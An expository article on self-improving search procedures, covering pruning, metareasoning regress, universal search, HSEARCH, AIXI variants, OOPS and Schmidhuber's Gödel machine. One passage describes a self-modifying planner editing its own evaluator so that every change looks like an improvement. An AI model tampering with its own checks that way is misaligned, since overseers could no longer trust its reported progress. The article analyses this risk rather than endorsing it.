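# Self-improving search procedures: Gödel machines, learned optimisers and learned planners

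## Why searching over plans is expensive, and what it means to improve a search

A self-improving search procedure looks for solutions and also changes how it looks for them. Much of artificial intelligence is search in a broad sense. A chess program searches through moves, a theorem prover through proofs, and a training run through settings of a network's parameters. In each case a rule, called the search procedure, generates candidates, evaluates them and decides which to try next. Programmers usually write this rule by hand, and it stays fixed while the system runs. Researchers have also proposed systems that learn or rewrite the rule. Some reuse parts of programs that solved earlier problems. The Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Other systems learn the update rule that trains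 a model, or learn where to look in a space of possibilities, and some recent agents built on language models edit the code they run on. All of these respond to the same difficulty, which is easiest to see in an agent that makes plans.

### The cost of listing every plan

An agent that chooses actions by their predicted results needs a model that forecasts what each action will lead to, a preference over outcomes, and a step that outputs the action whose predicted outcome it most prefers. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, lists these parts and gives a chess program as a narrow example. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write the same idea as arg max *f*(*a*), meaning the action *a* with the highest score *f*(*a*).

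The formula doesn't specify how to find that action. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes the most literal method. The agent takes the first candidate as its best so far, evaluates each of the others in turn, switches to any that scores at least as well as the current best, and returns the last one it kept. With *N* candidates this takes *N* evaluations, which is fine when *N* is small.

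*N* is enormous when searching over plans. An agent with 10 options at each of 20 steps has 10<sup>20</sup> possible plans. At a billion evaluations a second, checking them all takes 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or about 3,200 years. A computer a thousand times faster would finish in a little over three years, but looking three steps further ahead would cancel the speedup. In general, *b* options at each of *d* steps give *b<sup>d</sup>* plans, where *b* is called the branching factor.

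If a heuristic, or rule of thumb, discards eight of the ten options at every step before the agent follows them further, 2<sup>20</sup> plans remain, about a million, and searching them takes a millisecond. The effective branching factor, the number of options per step that the search follows up, has fallen from 10 to 2, with the same model, goal and computer.

However, the heuristic may discard the best plan. If it keeps the right option 99% of the time at each step, independently, the best plan survives all 20 steps with a probability of about 82%. At 90% per step, the probability falls to 12%. An agent that needs the single best plan, rather than a decent one, therefore needs a very good heuristic before it can safely prune this heavily.

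Some pruning methods still make the same choice as a full search. One is alpha–beta pruning, long the standard method in chess programs, which abandons a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than a move already examined. How much it saves depends on how well the program guesses which moves to examine first. The worst ordering saves nothing, while perfect ordering cuts the number of positions examined to roughly the square root of *b<sup>d</sup>*, so the program can look about twice as far ahead for the same effort.

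Ortega and colleagues describe an agent that relies mainly on its guess about which candidates are good. It draws candidates at random from a prior distribution that encodes this guess, and stops at the first one that passes a test of being good enough. In a simulation with a million candidates, the number it inspected grew roughly in proportion to how demanding the test was, while each further increase in effort added less utility. The total number of candidates made no difference as long as the proportion of good ones stayed the same. If the prior put all its probability on the best candidate, the agent would inspect only that one.

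*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game chess match between AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess only by playing itself, and Stockfish, a champion program with handcrafted rules. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, or about 5 million and 4 billion in a one-minute move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The search favours moves that have a high probability and a high estimated value and that it has not yet visited often.

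The position counts make AlphaZero's search look somewhat more efficient than it was. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's TPU chips and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, and one pass through a deep network takes far more arithmetic than one handcrafted evaluation. Training also took a lot of computation, with 5,000 TPUs used only to generate practice games. Much of the computation behind AlphaZero's good search was therefore done before the match. Still, Stockfish had an equally correct model of chess and the same goal, so these are not enough to make a strong planner. Most of the difference lies in which possibilities the planner searches.

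### Deciding how to search

An agent that steers its own search works on two levels. At the object level, it looks for an answer to the task, such as which plan to carry out. At the meta level, it chooses or changes how it searches, such as which option to examine next, how many to keep, and when to stop. *Metareasoning*, an introduction to the subject, adds a ground level below these two, where the agent acts in the world. Its meta level includes both controlling computations and monitoring the reasoning.

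*Learning to select computations* (2017) makes the parallel between the levels exact by treating the meta level as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, with states, actions, transitions and rewards. At the object level, the states describe the world and the actions are physical. At the meta level, the states are the agent's beliefs, the actions are computations, and a transition is the change that a computation makes to the beliefs. The reward is the quality of the eventual decision minus a penalty for the computing used, and the value of a computation is its contribution to that reward. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) uses the same definition in work on how language models reason.

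That term matters because choosing how to search also takes computation. Suppose that in the 20-step problem the heuristic needs a microsecond to rank the ten options at each point, a thousand times as long as evaluating a finished plan. The search visits about a million such points, so it now takes a second instead of a millisecond, still far less than the 3,200 years an exhaustive search would take. If each ranking took an hour, the search would run for about 120 years. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) addresses how to divide a budget between solving the problem and deciding how to solve it, and warns that meta-level deliberation can consume a significant part of that budget.

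If choosing a search procedure is itself a problem that takes computation, then the agent could search for a good way of choosing, then for a good way of finding that, and so on. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. The base problem, D<sub>0</sub>, is a choice among sums of money. D<sub>1</sub> adds the choice among ways of deliberating about the sums, D<sub>2</sub> adds ways of selecting a way of deliberating, and the same reasoning produces further levels. Thorstad notes that the effort needed to solve these problems rises rapidly with the level, while the benefit soon shrinks.

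The LessWrong post *embedded self justification or something like that*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, illustrates the regress with a parable. An agent finds a faster way of making decisions, then a better way of finding such ways, and keeps shifting its effort to higher levels. Meanwhile, it has not moved on the object level for a long time, and a dumb, fast predator eats it. One commenter adds that if each level has to compare several versions of the level below, the number of runs multiplies. With ten versions per level, comparing search procedures takes ten runs, comparing ways of picking a search procedure takes a hundred, and the next level takes a thousand.

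Thorstad describes proofs that the regress of problems about how to deliberate converges, typically after an uncountable number of levels, on a final problem that covers all the agent's options, including every way of deliberating. This may settle what a rational choice would be, but it doesn't help a machine with finite computing resources, which can never reach that final problem.

In practice there are two ways to end the regress. The more common one is to fix a top level, where the designer accepts a rule without testing it against alternatives. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), a proposal for reasoners with limited resources, does this openly, stating that "at some level, one has to take one's chances". nostalgebraist calls whatever remains untested the boundary and everything open to scrutiny the interior, and gives the example of a business that reviews its projects and also how it reviews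 them. Nobody reviews that second kind of review, so it is part of the boundary.

The alternative is a system that can revise its own top level. Another commenter on the post observes that after the first few levels the layers would start to look alike, so layer 3 might as well optimise both layer 2 and itself. nostalgebraist doubts a related idea, that a decision procedure could simply be applied to itself. He argues that any procedure good enough to work in general has many internal parts, and that the small choices inside those parts are made without the full procedure. This seems to limit how thoroughly a system can examine itself, but it does not show that a layer cannot optimise itself.

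A strict separation of levels might not hold anyway. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *making decisions in a real computer an argument for meta*, points out that whether changing a line of code would be good or bad is an ordinary question about the world, even when the line is in the agent's own source code. An agent with special rules for changing itself could still build a successor under its ordinary rules. Demski and Garrabrant draw the same contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside and optimises only the game, not the brain he thinks with. Emmy is part of the environment she acts on and is made of the same stuff, so she can also improve her own workings.

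People still have to write the first version of a self-improving loop. That version evaluates its first change using rules that have not themselves been evaluated.

### Proposers and acceptance tests

Any system that improves its search repeats the same cycle. A proposer generates a candidate change to the search procedure, such as a new heuristic, a new set of network weights or an edited line of code. An acceptance test determines whether the system keeps the change. If it does, it uses the altered procedure from then on. When the test relies on a score, the code, benchmark or model that produces the score is called the evaluator.

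AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, shows all the parts. Each round of training produced a new player, which played a series of games against the best player so far. Silver and colleagues report that the new player replaced the best one only if it won more than 55% of the games. The winner then generated the games from which the next player learned, so each accepted change affected all later training.

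Such a test can give the wrong result. A new player exactly as strong as the old one would win at least 55 of 100 games about 18% of the time, and at least 220 of 400 about 2.6% of the time. Playing more games makes the test more reliable but uses computation that could have gone into training.

AlphaZero dropped the match. It keeps a single network and updates it continually, and the only thing that resembles an acceptance test is the training loss that each update aims to reduce:

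*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**<sup>T</sup> log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the actual result of a game and *v* is the result the network predicted. The vector **p** holds the network's probabilities for each move, and **π** holds the probabilities produced by the search. The last term discourages large weights θ. The middle term improves the search by moving **p** towards **π**, which reflects the search's lookahead, so the next search starts from better probabilities. Each new network goes into use without being checked against the old one. Other systems keep a change only if it passes a much stricter test, which can be as strict as a mathematical proof. As a result, they improve more slowly or fail to adopt some good changes.

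### Better answers, better searchers, better improvers

"Self-improvement" can refer to quite different things, and the differences matter for what a system can gain. Consider a program that plans delivery routes.

On Tuesday night, the program searches for a shorter version of one route and cuts it from 90 kilometres to 80. This improves the route but not the search method, so on Wednesday, with a new list of addresses, the program searches exactly as before and takes just as long.

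Suppose the program studies a year of old routes and learns which next stops are rarely worth considering, so that it follows up two options at each stop instead of ten. It has improved the searcher, which helps with every later route. But the code that learned this heuristic is still as the programmer wrote it, so it will be no better at learning the next one.

AlphaZero belongs in this category, even though its training looks circular. The network guides the search, the search produces the training data, and the data improve the network, but the rule for updating the weights stays the same. Hay's *Principles of Metalevel Control* describes another example, in which reinforcement learning (training by reward) produced a policy for steering tree search in the board game Hex. The policy beat the standard hand-designed rule when the budget of computations was small, but the learning algorithm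 itself did not change.

Finally, the route planner could be allowed to change its learning code as well. It might find that it learns useful heuristics sooner by studying only the routes where its first guess was badly wrong. It would then rewrite the learning code to do this, and use the new code to look for further changes, including changes to the learning code itself. The process that improves the searcher would now be improving itself, and only this is self-reference. A separate tuning program with fixed rules could also adjust the learning code, but that would only add a level, and nothing would test the tuning program at the top.

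A program that can modify itself can also change the test that decides which modifications to keep. Demski and Garrabrant ask how Emmy can be sure that she changes herself only in ways that help, and that she does not alter her original goals. If the route planner can edit the code that measures distance, an edit that lowers every measured distance by 10% will look like a clear improvement. If the program keeps that edit, it will judge all later changes using the wrong distances.

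## Searching the space of programs: Levin, Hutter and the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

A planner can search for a program that prints a good plan instead of searching through plans directly. The program may be far shorter than the plan. For example, an instruction of a few words can produce a plan that repeats one action a million times. This approach covers almost any kind of problem, since a program can output a route, a proof or another program. However, there is no general way to tell how long an untried program will run or whether it will ever stop, so a search that runs each candidate to the end before starting the next may never get past the first one.

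### Running every program at once

Leonid Levin published a way round this in 1973. His universal search runs all programs side by side, giving each a share of time that halves with every extra bit of length. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) describes a version that works in phases. Each program *p* has a probability *P*(*p*), which for a program of *l* bits is typically 2<sup>−*l*</sup>. In phase *i*, the search takes every program with a probability of at least 2<sup>−*i*</sup> and runs it for up to 2<sup>*i*</sup>·*P*(*p*) steps, including those needed to check whether its output solves the problem. If no program succeeds, the next phase doubles each program's step limit and admits programs one bit longer.

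In phase 10, for instance, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps, a 9-bit program gets two and a 10-bit program gets one. If no program is the beginning of another, the probabilities add up to at most 1, so the whole phase takes at most 2<sup>10</sup> steps.

Suppose the only program that solves a problem is 20 bits long and needs 1,000 steps. Its share first reaches 1,000 steps in phase 30, when it gets 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. Phase 30 takes at most 2<sup>30</sup> steps, about 1.07 billion, and the earlier phases together take about as many again. The search therefore takes on the order of a billion steps to find this 1,000-step program.

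Universal search is slower than the fastest program for a class of problems by a factor of roughly 2<sup>*l*</sup>, where *l* is the length of that program. This factor does not depend on the size of the instance, so the method is optimal up to a constant factor. If a larger instance takes the fastest program a million steps instead of a thousand, the search also takes about a thousand times as long.

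Schmidhuber also uses a stricter standard, bias-optimality, which takes *P* as the searcher's initial bias. A searcher is *n*-bias-optimal if, given a total time *T*, it is guaranteed to solve any problem that has a solution *p* needing no more than *P*(*p*)·*T*/*n* steps, including the test. With *n* = 1, no candidate gets a larger share of the total time than its probability. The standard only measures how well the searcher allocates its time given *P*, so a searcher with a poor *P* can still be bias-optimal.

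For long programs the constant makes the method useless. Schmidhuber quotes Levin as saying, "Only math nerds would consider 2<sup>500</sup> finite." At a billion steps a second, the search for the 20-bit program takes about two seconds. A 40-bit program with the same running time would take 26 days to find, and a 60-bit one, shorter than eight characters of ordinary text, would take about 75,000 years.

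The idea does work when there are few candidates. A programmer who doesn't know whether depth-first or breadth-first search will suit a problem can run both in parallel, which takes at most about twice as long as the better one would alone.

Universal search never changes its probabilities, its schedule or its check, so solving one problem does not make it faster on the next. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) discusses a cruder scheme that gives the first program on a list every second step, the second program every second step of those remaining, and so on. He notes that this scheme is at most a constant factor slower than the phased version of universal search, because the phased version is itself a program on the list. Universal search thus already runs every better search procedure as one of its candidates, but a search procedure takes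 many bits to write down, so its share of the time is tiny.

### Searching for proofs instead of checking answers

Universal search needs a quick way to check answers, which some problems lack. Hutter's example is multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, where he knew of no check that took fewer than about *n*<sup>2.81</sup> steps, as many as the fast multiplication method he cites. His own algorithm, HSEARCH, relies on proofs instead. It starts from a program *p*\* that computes the right answer, perhaps slowly, or from a formal specification of the answer. It then runs three processes in parallel:

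1. With 10% of the time, it goes through all proofs in a formal system, in order of length. Whenever a proof shows that some program computes the same function as *p*\* and finishes within a stated time bound, HSEARCH adds the program and its bound to a list.
2. With another 10%, it calculates what the bounds on the list come to for the actual input, and notes which program has the lowest.
3. With the remaining 80%, it runs the program with the lowest bound so far for 1 step, then from the start again for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and switches whenever a better program has turned up. When a run finishes, its output is the answer.

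No check is needed at the end, because the proof has already established that the program is correct. For any program *p* that provably computes the right function within a provable bound *t<sub>p</sub>*(*x*), Hutter shows that the total time on input *x* is at most

5·*t<sub>p</sub>*(*x*) + *d<sub>p</sub>*·time(*t<sub>p</sub>*(*x*)) + *c<sub>p</sub>*

where time(*t<sub>p</sub>*(*x*)) is the time it takes to calculate the bound, and *c<sub>p</sub>* and *d<sub>p</sub>* depend on the program but not on the input. If someone could prove that a method multiplies matrices in *n*<sup>2</sup> log *n* steps, then HSEARCH, started today from the schoolbook method, would take about five times that for large enough *n*. It would do so even if nobody ever found the method. Some problems have no fastest program at all, only an endless series of faster ones, but HSEARCH avoids this difficulty by considering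 only programs with proofs.

The factor that multiplies the running time has shrunk from 2<sup>*l*</sup> to 5. Hutter could reduce it only to just above 4, while Schmidhuber, citing a personal communication from Hutter, puts it at just above 1. This hardly matters in practice, because the large number of steps has moved into *c<sub>p</sub>*, which grows as 2<sup>*L*</sup> with the length *L* of the proof in bits. A proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, makes *c<sub>p</sub>* more than 10<sup>300</sup> steps. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous". The proof system, the order in which HSEARCH goes through proofs, and the 10/10/80 split never change, so finding a fast program does not speed up the search for the next proof.

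### AIXI and an agent that predicts itself

An agent faces a harder problem, since it has to act before it knows what its environment is like. Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that treats every computable environment as a possible explanation of what it has observed, and gives simpler ones more weight. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all these environments, assuming it will act optimally from then on. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIXI formally as following the optimal policy for the mixture *ξ* = Σ *w*(*ν*)·*ν*, where *w*(*ν*) is the weight of environment *ν*.

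No computer can run AIXI. Hutter's AIXI(*t*,*l*) is a computable version that only considers policies written as programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. During set-up, the agent goes through all proofs of up to *L* bits and keeps the programs proved never to overestimate their reward. At every step after that, it runs all of these programs and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives a set-up time of order *L*²·2<sup>*L*</sup> and a time per action of order *t*·2<sup>*l*</sup>. If each program took one second and *l* were only 20 bits, the agent could need 12 days for each action.

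AIXI(*t*,*l*) can switch to a different policy at every step, but its method for choosing among policies is fixed. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, one participant says that if the agent's output could alter its source code, it would probably no longer be AIXI(*t*,*l*) after the first change. The participant expects the rewritten agent to be useless, because the original starts without a good model of what changing its own code does.

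Exhaustive planning also wastes work, because the agent plans afresh after every observation. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) propose an agent, Self-AIXI, that learns from its own past decisions instead. Besides the mixture *ξ* over environments, it keeps a mixture *ζ* over policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. For each action *a* after a history *h*, it estimates *Q*(*h*,*a*), the reward it expects if it takes *a* now and then behaves as *ζ* predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate. This action may be slightly better than what *ζ* predicted, and *ζ* learns from it, so the next estimates assume slightly better future behaviour. Similarly, AlphaZero's network learns to predict the moves that its search prefers.

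Catt and colleagues report a proof that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's. They also compared computable approximations of the two agents in five environments, and the Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two. The proof assumes that the environments Self-AIXI considers include the true one, and that the policies it considers include its own. The second assumption is circular, because Self-AIXI's policy depends on the whole set of policies. The proof also assumes off-policy sensibility, which roughly means that the agent's estimates can be trusted even for courses of action it does not take.

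Kim and Lee later called the assumptions behind this result unjustified, and Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) proved in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI. For example, suppose the agent's usual move earns a small reward, while two unusual moves in a row earn a large one. If the agent expects to go back to its usual move after one unusual move, it has no reason to make the first. It then never reaches the situation where the second would clearly be worthwhile, so it never learns that it would make that move.

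Kim and Lee fix this by having the agent choose at random a small fraction of the time. In the example, it would then sometimes make the first unusual move by chance, see that the second is rewarded, and learn to expect such moves of itself. They prove that Self-AIXI then comes within a small margin of optimal performance, and that the margin depends on how often it acts at random. They no longer need to assume off-policy sensibility, but the agent's policy must still be among those it considers. One way to ensure this is to use reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Self-AIXI learns a model of its own behaviour, but it always uses the same rule to turn that model into an action.

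### Reusing earlier solutions

Universal search would be much faster if it could reuse solutions to earlier problems. The solution in the earlier example was 20 bits long. If most of those bits repeat what an earlier program did, and a short instruction can call that program, 10 new bits might be enough. A 10-bit program gets its 1,024 steps in phase 20 instead of phase 30, so the search takes about a million steps instead of a billion.

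Schmidhuber and his colleagues had tried adaptive Levin search, which raises the probability of each successful program by a fixed learning rate and lowers the others to match. This can slow the search if the next problem is different. The rule for changing the probabilities is also fixed, so it can't improve with experience.

The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) takes a series of tasks and stores each successful program in memory that later programs cannot overwrite. Schmidhuber calls this freezing. Later programs can call frozen code or copy it elsewhere and edit the copy. Freezing a program does not lower the probability of any other program that could already run.

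OOPS builds each program one instruction at a time and runs it while building it. When the run reaches the end of the code written so far, OOPS tries the possible next instructions in turn, each with a time limit that depends on its probability. The part that has already run, called the prefix, can change these probabilities. For example, a prefix might make the instructions used in an earlier solution more likely, so that OOPS gives more time to continuations containing them. OOPS finds out whether such a prefix leads to a solution sooner by trying it, as it does with any other code, so the same search covers both solutions and better ways of searching. After each attempt, OOPS undoes whatever the program changed, including the probabilities.

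For each new task, OOPS spends half its search time on programs that begin with the most recent successful program and half on programs that start afresh. It needs to test the extended programs only on the new task. The frozen program they begin with already solves the earlier tasks without requesting further instructions, so the added code never runs on them. A fresh program may fail on earlier tasks, so if the aim is one program for the whole series, OOPS must test it on every task so far.

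Schmidhuber calculates that OOPS is 8-bias-optimal. It can lose a factor of 2 by dividing the time in half, another by doubling the time limit until it is long enough, and a third by undoing changes. Universal search also loses the factor of 2 from doubling, so reuse has to make up for a factor of at most 4. In the example, the net saving would still be at least about 250-fold.

It is harder to say how often reuse will help. Two programs picked at random have almost nothing in common, and Schmidhuber accepts that OOPS gains only when successive tasks are related. He argues that they usually are, since teachers set similar exercises of increasing difficulty and engineers try to improve on their last design. But OOPS does not invent easier tasks for itself, and working through a badly chosen series can take longer than going straight to the final task. Useful parts also become harder to find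 as the stock of frozen programs grows.

### The Towers of Hanoi experiment

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, or more than a billion for 30 disks. By Schmidhuber's account, earlier reinforcement learners had solved it with three disks, and standard planning programs tended to fail beyond 15. A short recursive program, one that calls itself on a smaller version of the problem, solves the puzzle for any number of disks.

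Starting from scratch, OOPS had not got beyond three disks after a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber therefore gave it an easier series of tasks to solve first, writing *n* ones followed by *n* twos for *n* from 1 to 30. OOPS found long, clumsy programs for the first five tasks, but at *n* = 6 it replaced them with a short recursive program that worked for every *n*. The series took about a third of a day.

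OOPS then moved on to the Hanoi tasks. It solved the one-disk case in under a millisecond but needed more than a day for two disks. After about three days in total, it had found a program for three disks that also solved every case up to 30 disks. The whole run of 60 tasks took four days, and OOPS tested about 94 billion prefixes.

The final program has ten instructions. The first three form a prefix that looks up the frozen program for ones and twos and raises the probability of every instruction in it, including those for defining a procedure and making it call itself. The other seven use these instructions to build the Hanoi procedure. OOPS had learned from the easier series which instructions are useful for recursion, and the final program doesn't call the earlier solution.

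Schmidhuber reports that this accelerated the search "by a factor of 1000 or so". He based the figure on a comparison of probabilities and did not time a complete search without the training. The ten-instruction program had a probability of 9.3 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. Without the earlier solution, the seven essential instructions would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, about 2,000 times lower, and he estimates that the search would have taken several years instead of a few days. The estimate is reasonable because OOPS allocates time by probability, but it applies to one pair of task series.

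Schmidhuber also supplied a good deal by hand, which he describes in detail. OOPS started with 73 instructions, including one that moves a disk and two that swap the roles of pegs. Before the Hanoi tasks, he made the instructions that refer to these three more probable, and he gave each program the number of disks. He also wrote the instruction that raises the probabilities of everything in a frozen program, and gave it a higher initial probability because he expected it to be useful. The successful prefix depends on this instruction, although OOPS itself found when to use it and on which program.

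The choice of instructions could have mattered even more than the training. Schmidhuber calculates that if he had kept only the seven instructions the Hanoi procedure needs, the procedure's probability would have been 1.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, about 13,000 times higher than with the training. OOPS could then have solved the ten-disk puzzle in under an hour without training on easier tasks first, but he could select those seven instructions only because he already knew the solution.

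Faster computers would not take OOPS very far beyond such problems if each new task needed much new code. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the limits of physics, could find 200 bits of additional code that runs for 10<sup>20</sup> steps in one minute. Finding 300 bits would remain out of reach for centuries.

A program in OOPS can change how the search continues from its own prefix, and later programs can reuse frozen code that does this. The programmer sets the instruction set, the starting probabilities, the equal division of time, the rule for freezing and the test of success, and these do not change. No program that OOPS finds can replace the loop that runs it, although Schmidhuber also proposed using OOPS to search for proofs inside the Gödel machine, which could rewrite that loop.

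## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine without a fixed outer loop. The machine can rewrite all of its own software, including the part that searches for improvements. A bad rewrite could easily break the machine, so it carries out a rewrite only after proving that the change will raise its expected reward.

Proofs also let an agent evaluate a program without running it. Universal search and OOPS test programs by running them, but an agent that has to earn reward throughout its life can't do this, because measuring the lifetime reward from one way of behaving takes the whole lifetime. A proof about a program's future reward may be far shorter than the program's run, and checking a finished proof is quick.

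### The policy, the proof searcher and the axioms

The machine runs once, for *T* steps. Its initial software, *p*, has two parts that share the processor. One is the running policy, which reads inputs from the environment and chooses actions. This policy can be any existing method, such as a standard reinforcement learner or Hutter's AIXI(*t*,*l*), even one that performs poorly. The other is the proof searcher, which looks for a rewrite of *p* together with a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile.

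The measure of what is worthwhile is a utility function, normally the total reward the machine can still expect:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E<sub>μ</sub>[ *r*(*time*) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ]

Here *s* is the entire contents of the machine's memory, *Env* is the state of the environment, and *r*(*τ*) is the reward at step *τ*. E<sub>μ</sub> is the average over possible futures, weighted by the probabilities μ that govern the environment. Searching for proofs uses up part of *T*, so *u* accounts for the time it takes. Hutter's bound for HSEARCH allows a constant overhead of any size, but a Gödel machine would receive no reward if its set-up took longer than its lifetime. The designer can choose a different *u*, such as one based on the worst case, as long as it is formally defined.

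To prove anything about *u*, the machine needs axioms, which are statements it may use without proof. Schmidhuber's design has six kinds:

| Kind of axiom | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step changes the machine's memory | Unless there is a jump, the pointer to the next instruction goes up by 1 |
| Reward | Which inputs count as reward, and what computations and actions cost | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
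| Environment | How inputs may depend on earlier outputs | The probabilities μ belong to a given set *M* |
| Uncertainty | The ordinary rules of arithmetic, probability and the handling of symbols | Rules for deriving how likely an input is to arrive within 15,597 steps |
| Initial state | What the memory contained at the start, including *p* | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 at step 1 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula for *u* |

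The environment axioms largely determine what the machine can prove. If they only place μ in the set *M*, a proof has to hold for every member of *M*, so a single environment in which the rewrite does worse blocks the proof. The designer can make proofs easier by also giving each environment a weight, but the machine's decisions then depend on those weights.

### How a program can contain its own description

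The initial state axioms describe the program, and they are also part of the program. This looks circular, since a full description of the program would have to include a description of the description, and so on. Schmidhuber replies that a piece of software can include a program that prints the whole of that software. An instruction in English can do the same:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

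Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the entire line, including the quoted part. The line contains only half of its own text, plus a rule for producing the whole from that half. Similarly, the Gödel machine can store a rule for reconstructing its initial memory and use it to generate the axiom for any particular bit on request, so it doesn't need to store a separate axiom for every bit.

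A quine is a program that prints its own code. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use quines and a related result, Kleene's second recursion theorem, to construct a program that simulates its own source code. They compare this with John von Neumann's design for a machine that builds copies of itself, which likewise has a working part and a tape that describes it.

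The machine has a complete description of its own code, but it still has to reason from that description or run the code to find out what the code will do in the next billion steps.

### From a proof to a switch

HSEARCH goes through proofs in order of length. The Gödel machine's initial searcher instead goes through proof techniques, which are programs that output proofs. This can save a great deal of time, because a short program can produce a very long proof, for example by repeating one argument for each of a million memory cells. The searcher divides its time among techniques as universal search does, so finding a given technique takes on the order of its running time divided by its starting probability.

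A proof technique can read any part of the memory and has a scratch area for its own calculations. It has six special instructions for building proofs and proposing rewrites. A successful run could go like this:

1. The searcher clears the scratch area and the current proof, and starts the technique.
2. The technique writes some code in the scratch area. The instruction *set-switchprog* makes this code the current candidate, called *switchprog*, which is a program that would carry out the rewrite.
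3. *get-axiom* adds an axiom to the proof, such as one about the hardware. *state2theorem* adds an observation of what part of the memory contains at a stated time.
4. *apply-rule* derives a new theorem from two earlier ones. If the chosen rule doesn't fit them, the technique stops. *delete-theorem* removes lines to free memory.
5. *check* compares the last line of the proof with the required form, the target theorem. If they match, it makes sure there is still time before the moment *t*<sub>1</sub> to which the theorem refers. It then changes a single bit, *switchbit*, from 0 to 1, waits until *t*<sub>1</sub> has passed, and starts *switchprog*.

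*switchprog* can overwrite any of the software, including the policy, the axioms, the proof searcher and *check*. It cannot change parts of the hardware, such as the clock.

A value can change while the machine is reading it, so *state2theorem* checks whether the requested part of the memory would stay the same during the reading, and adds nothing if it might change. It also labels each observation with a time step. In Schmidhuber's example, a request made at step 7,770,000 produces a statement about step 7,775,555, because the check and the reading of the clock take 5,555 steps.

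No other instruction can add a line to the proof, so each line is an axiom, an observation or a valid consequence of earlier lines. The acceptance test therefore only has to compare strings of symbols. The string it looks for is the target theorem:

*u*[*s*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) = 1), *Env*(*t*<sub>1</sub>)] > *u*[*s*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) = 0), *Env*(*t*<sub>1</sub>)]

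The sign ⊕ means "with this bit set as follows". The formula means that the machine's expected remaining reward is higher if it runs *switchprog* at time *t*<sub>1</sub> than if it leaves its software alone and continues to search. The time *t*<sub>1</sub> is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time.

### Why an accepted rewrite is optimal

The machine compares a single candidate with carrying on as before. This resembles greedy search, which takes the first improvement it finds and may miss a better one. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem rules this out, as follows:

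1. At *t*<sub>1</sub> the machine has two options. It can run the current *switchprog*, or it can continue with *p* unchanged.
2. If it continues, the proof searcher goes on looking, and the machine will make any later rewrite that passes the test. The utility of continuing therefore already includes whatever it would gain from later rewrites.
3. According to the target theorem, running the current *switchprog* has the higher utility.
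4. If waiting for another *switchprog* were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it from true axioms.

Schmidhuber's own version of the argument assumes that the axioms are consistent, but strictly they must also be true. If the environment axioms were consistent but described the wrong environment, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

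"Optimal" here means better than waiting, given the utility function, the axioms and the current proof searcher. A far better program may exist, but it adds nothing to the utility of continuing to search if the searcher would not find it and prove its value within the machine's lifetime. A poor searcher therefore makes the target theorem easier to satisfy, because even a mediocre rewrite is better than waiting for a search that is unlikely to achieve much. The optimality theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will find a rewrite. If it finds none, it runs its first policy until the end and wastes the time it spends on proofs.

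### One test for every level

Schmidhuber argues that the regress of meta levels collapses into a single level in a Gödel machine, because the machine has to prove that any rewrite, at any level, will raise its total expected reward. Suppose a rewrite makes the proof searcher twice as fast. It earns no reward directly, but later rewrites come sooner, and *u* includes the reward from those. A rewrite that helps the machine find ways to speed up the searcher has to pass the same test.

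This is also Schmidhuber's answer to people who ask what stops later changes from being destructive. In a lecture published as Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, he explains that the machine makes its first change only if it can prove that the change is a useful basis for all the later ones. More exactly, the machine proves that the change raises its total expected reward. Some later changes could still do harm, as long as the gains outweigh it, and there might be no later changes at all. He notes that if reward comes from repeating one action as fast as possible, the machine may delete its proof searcher.

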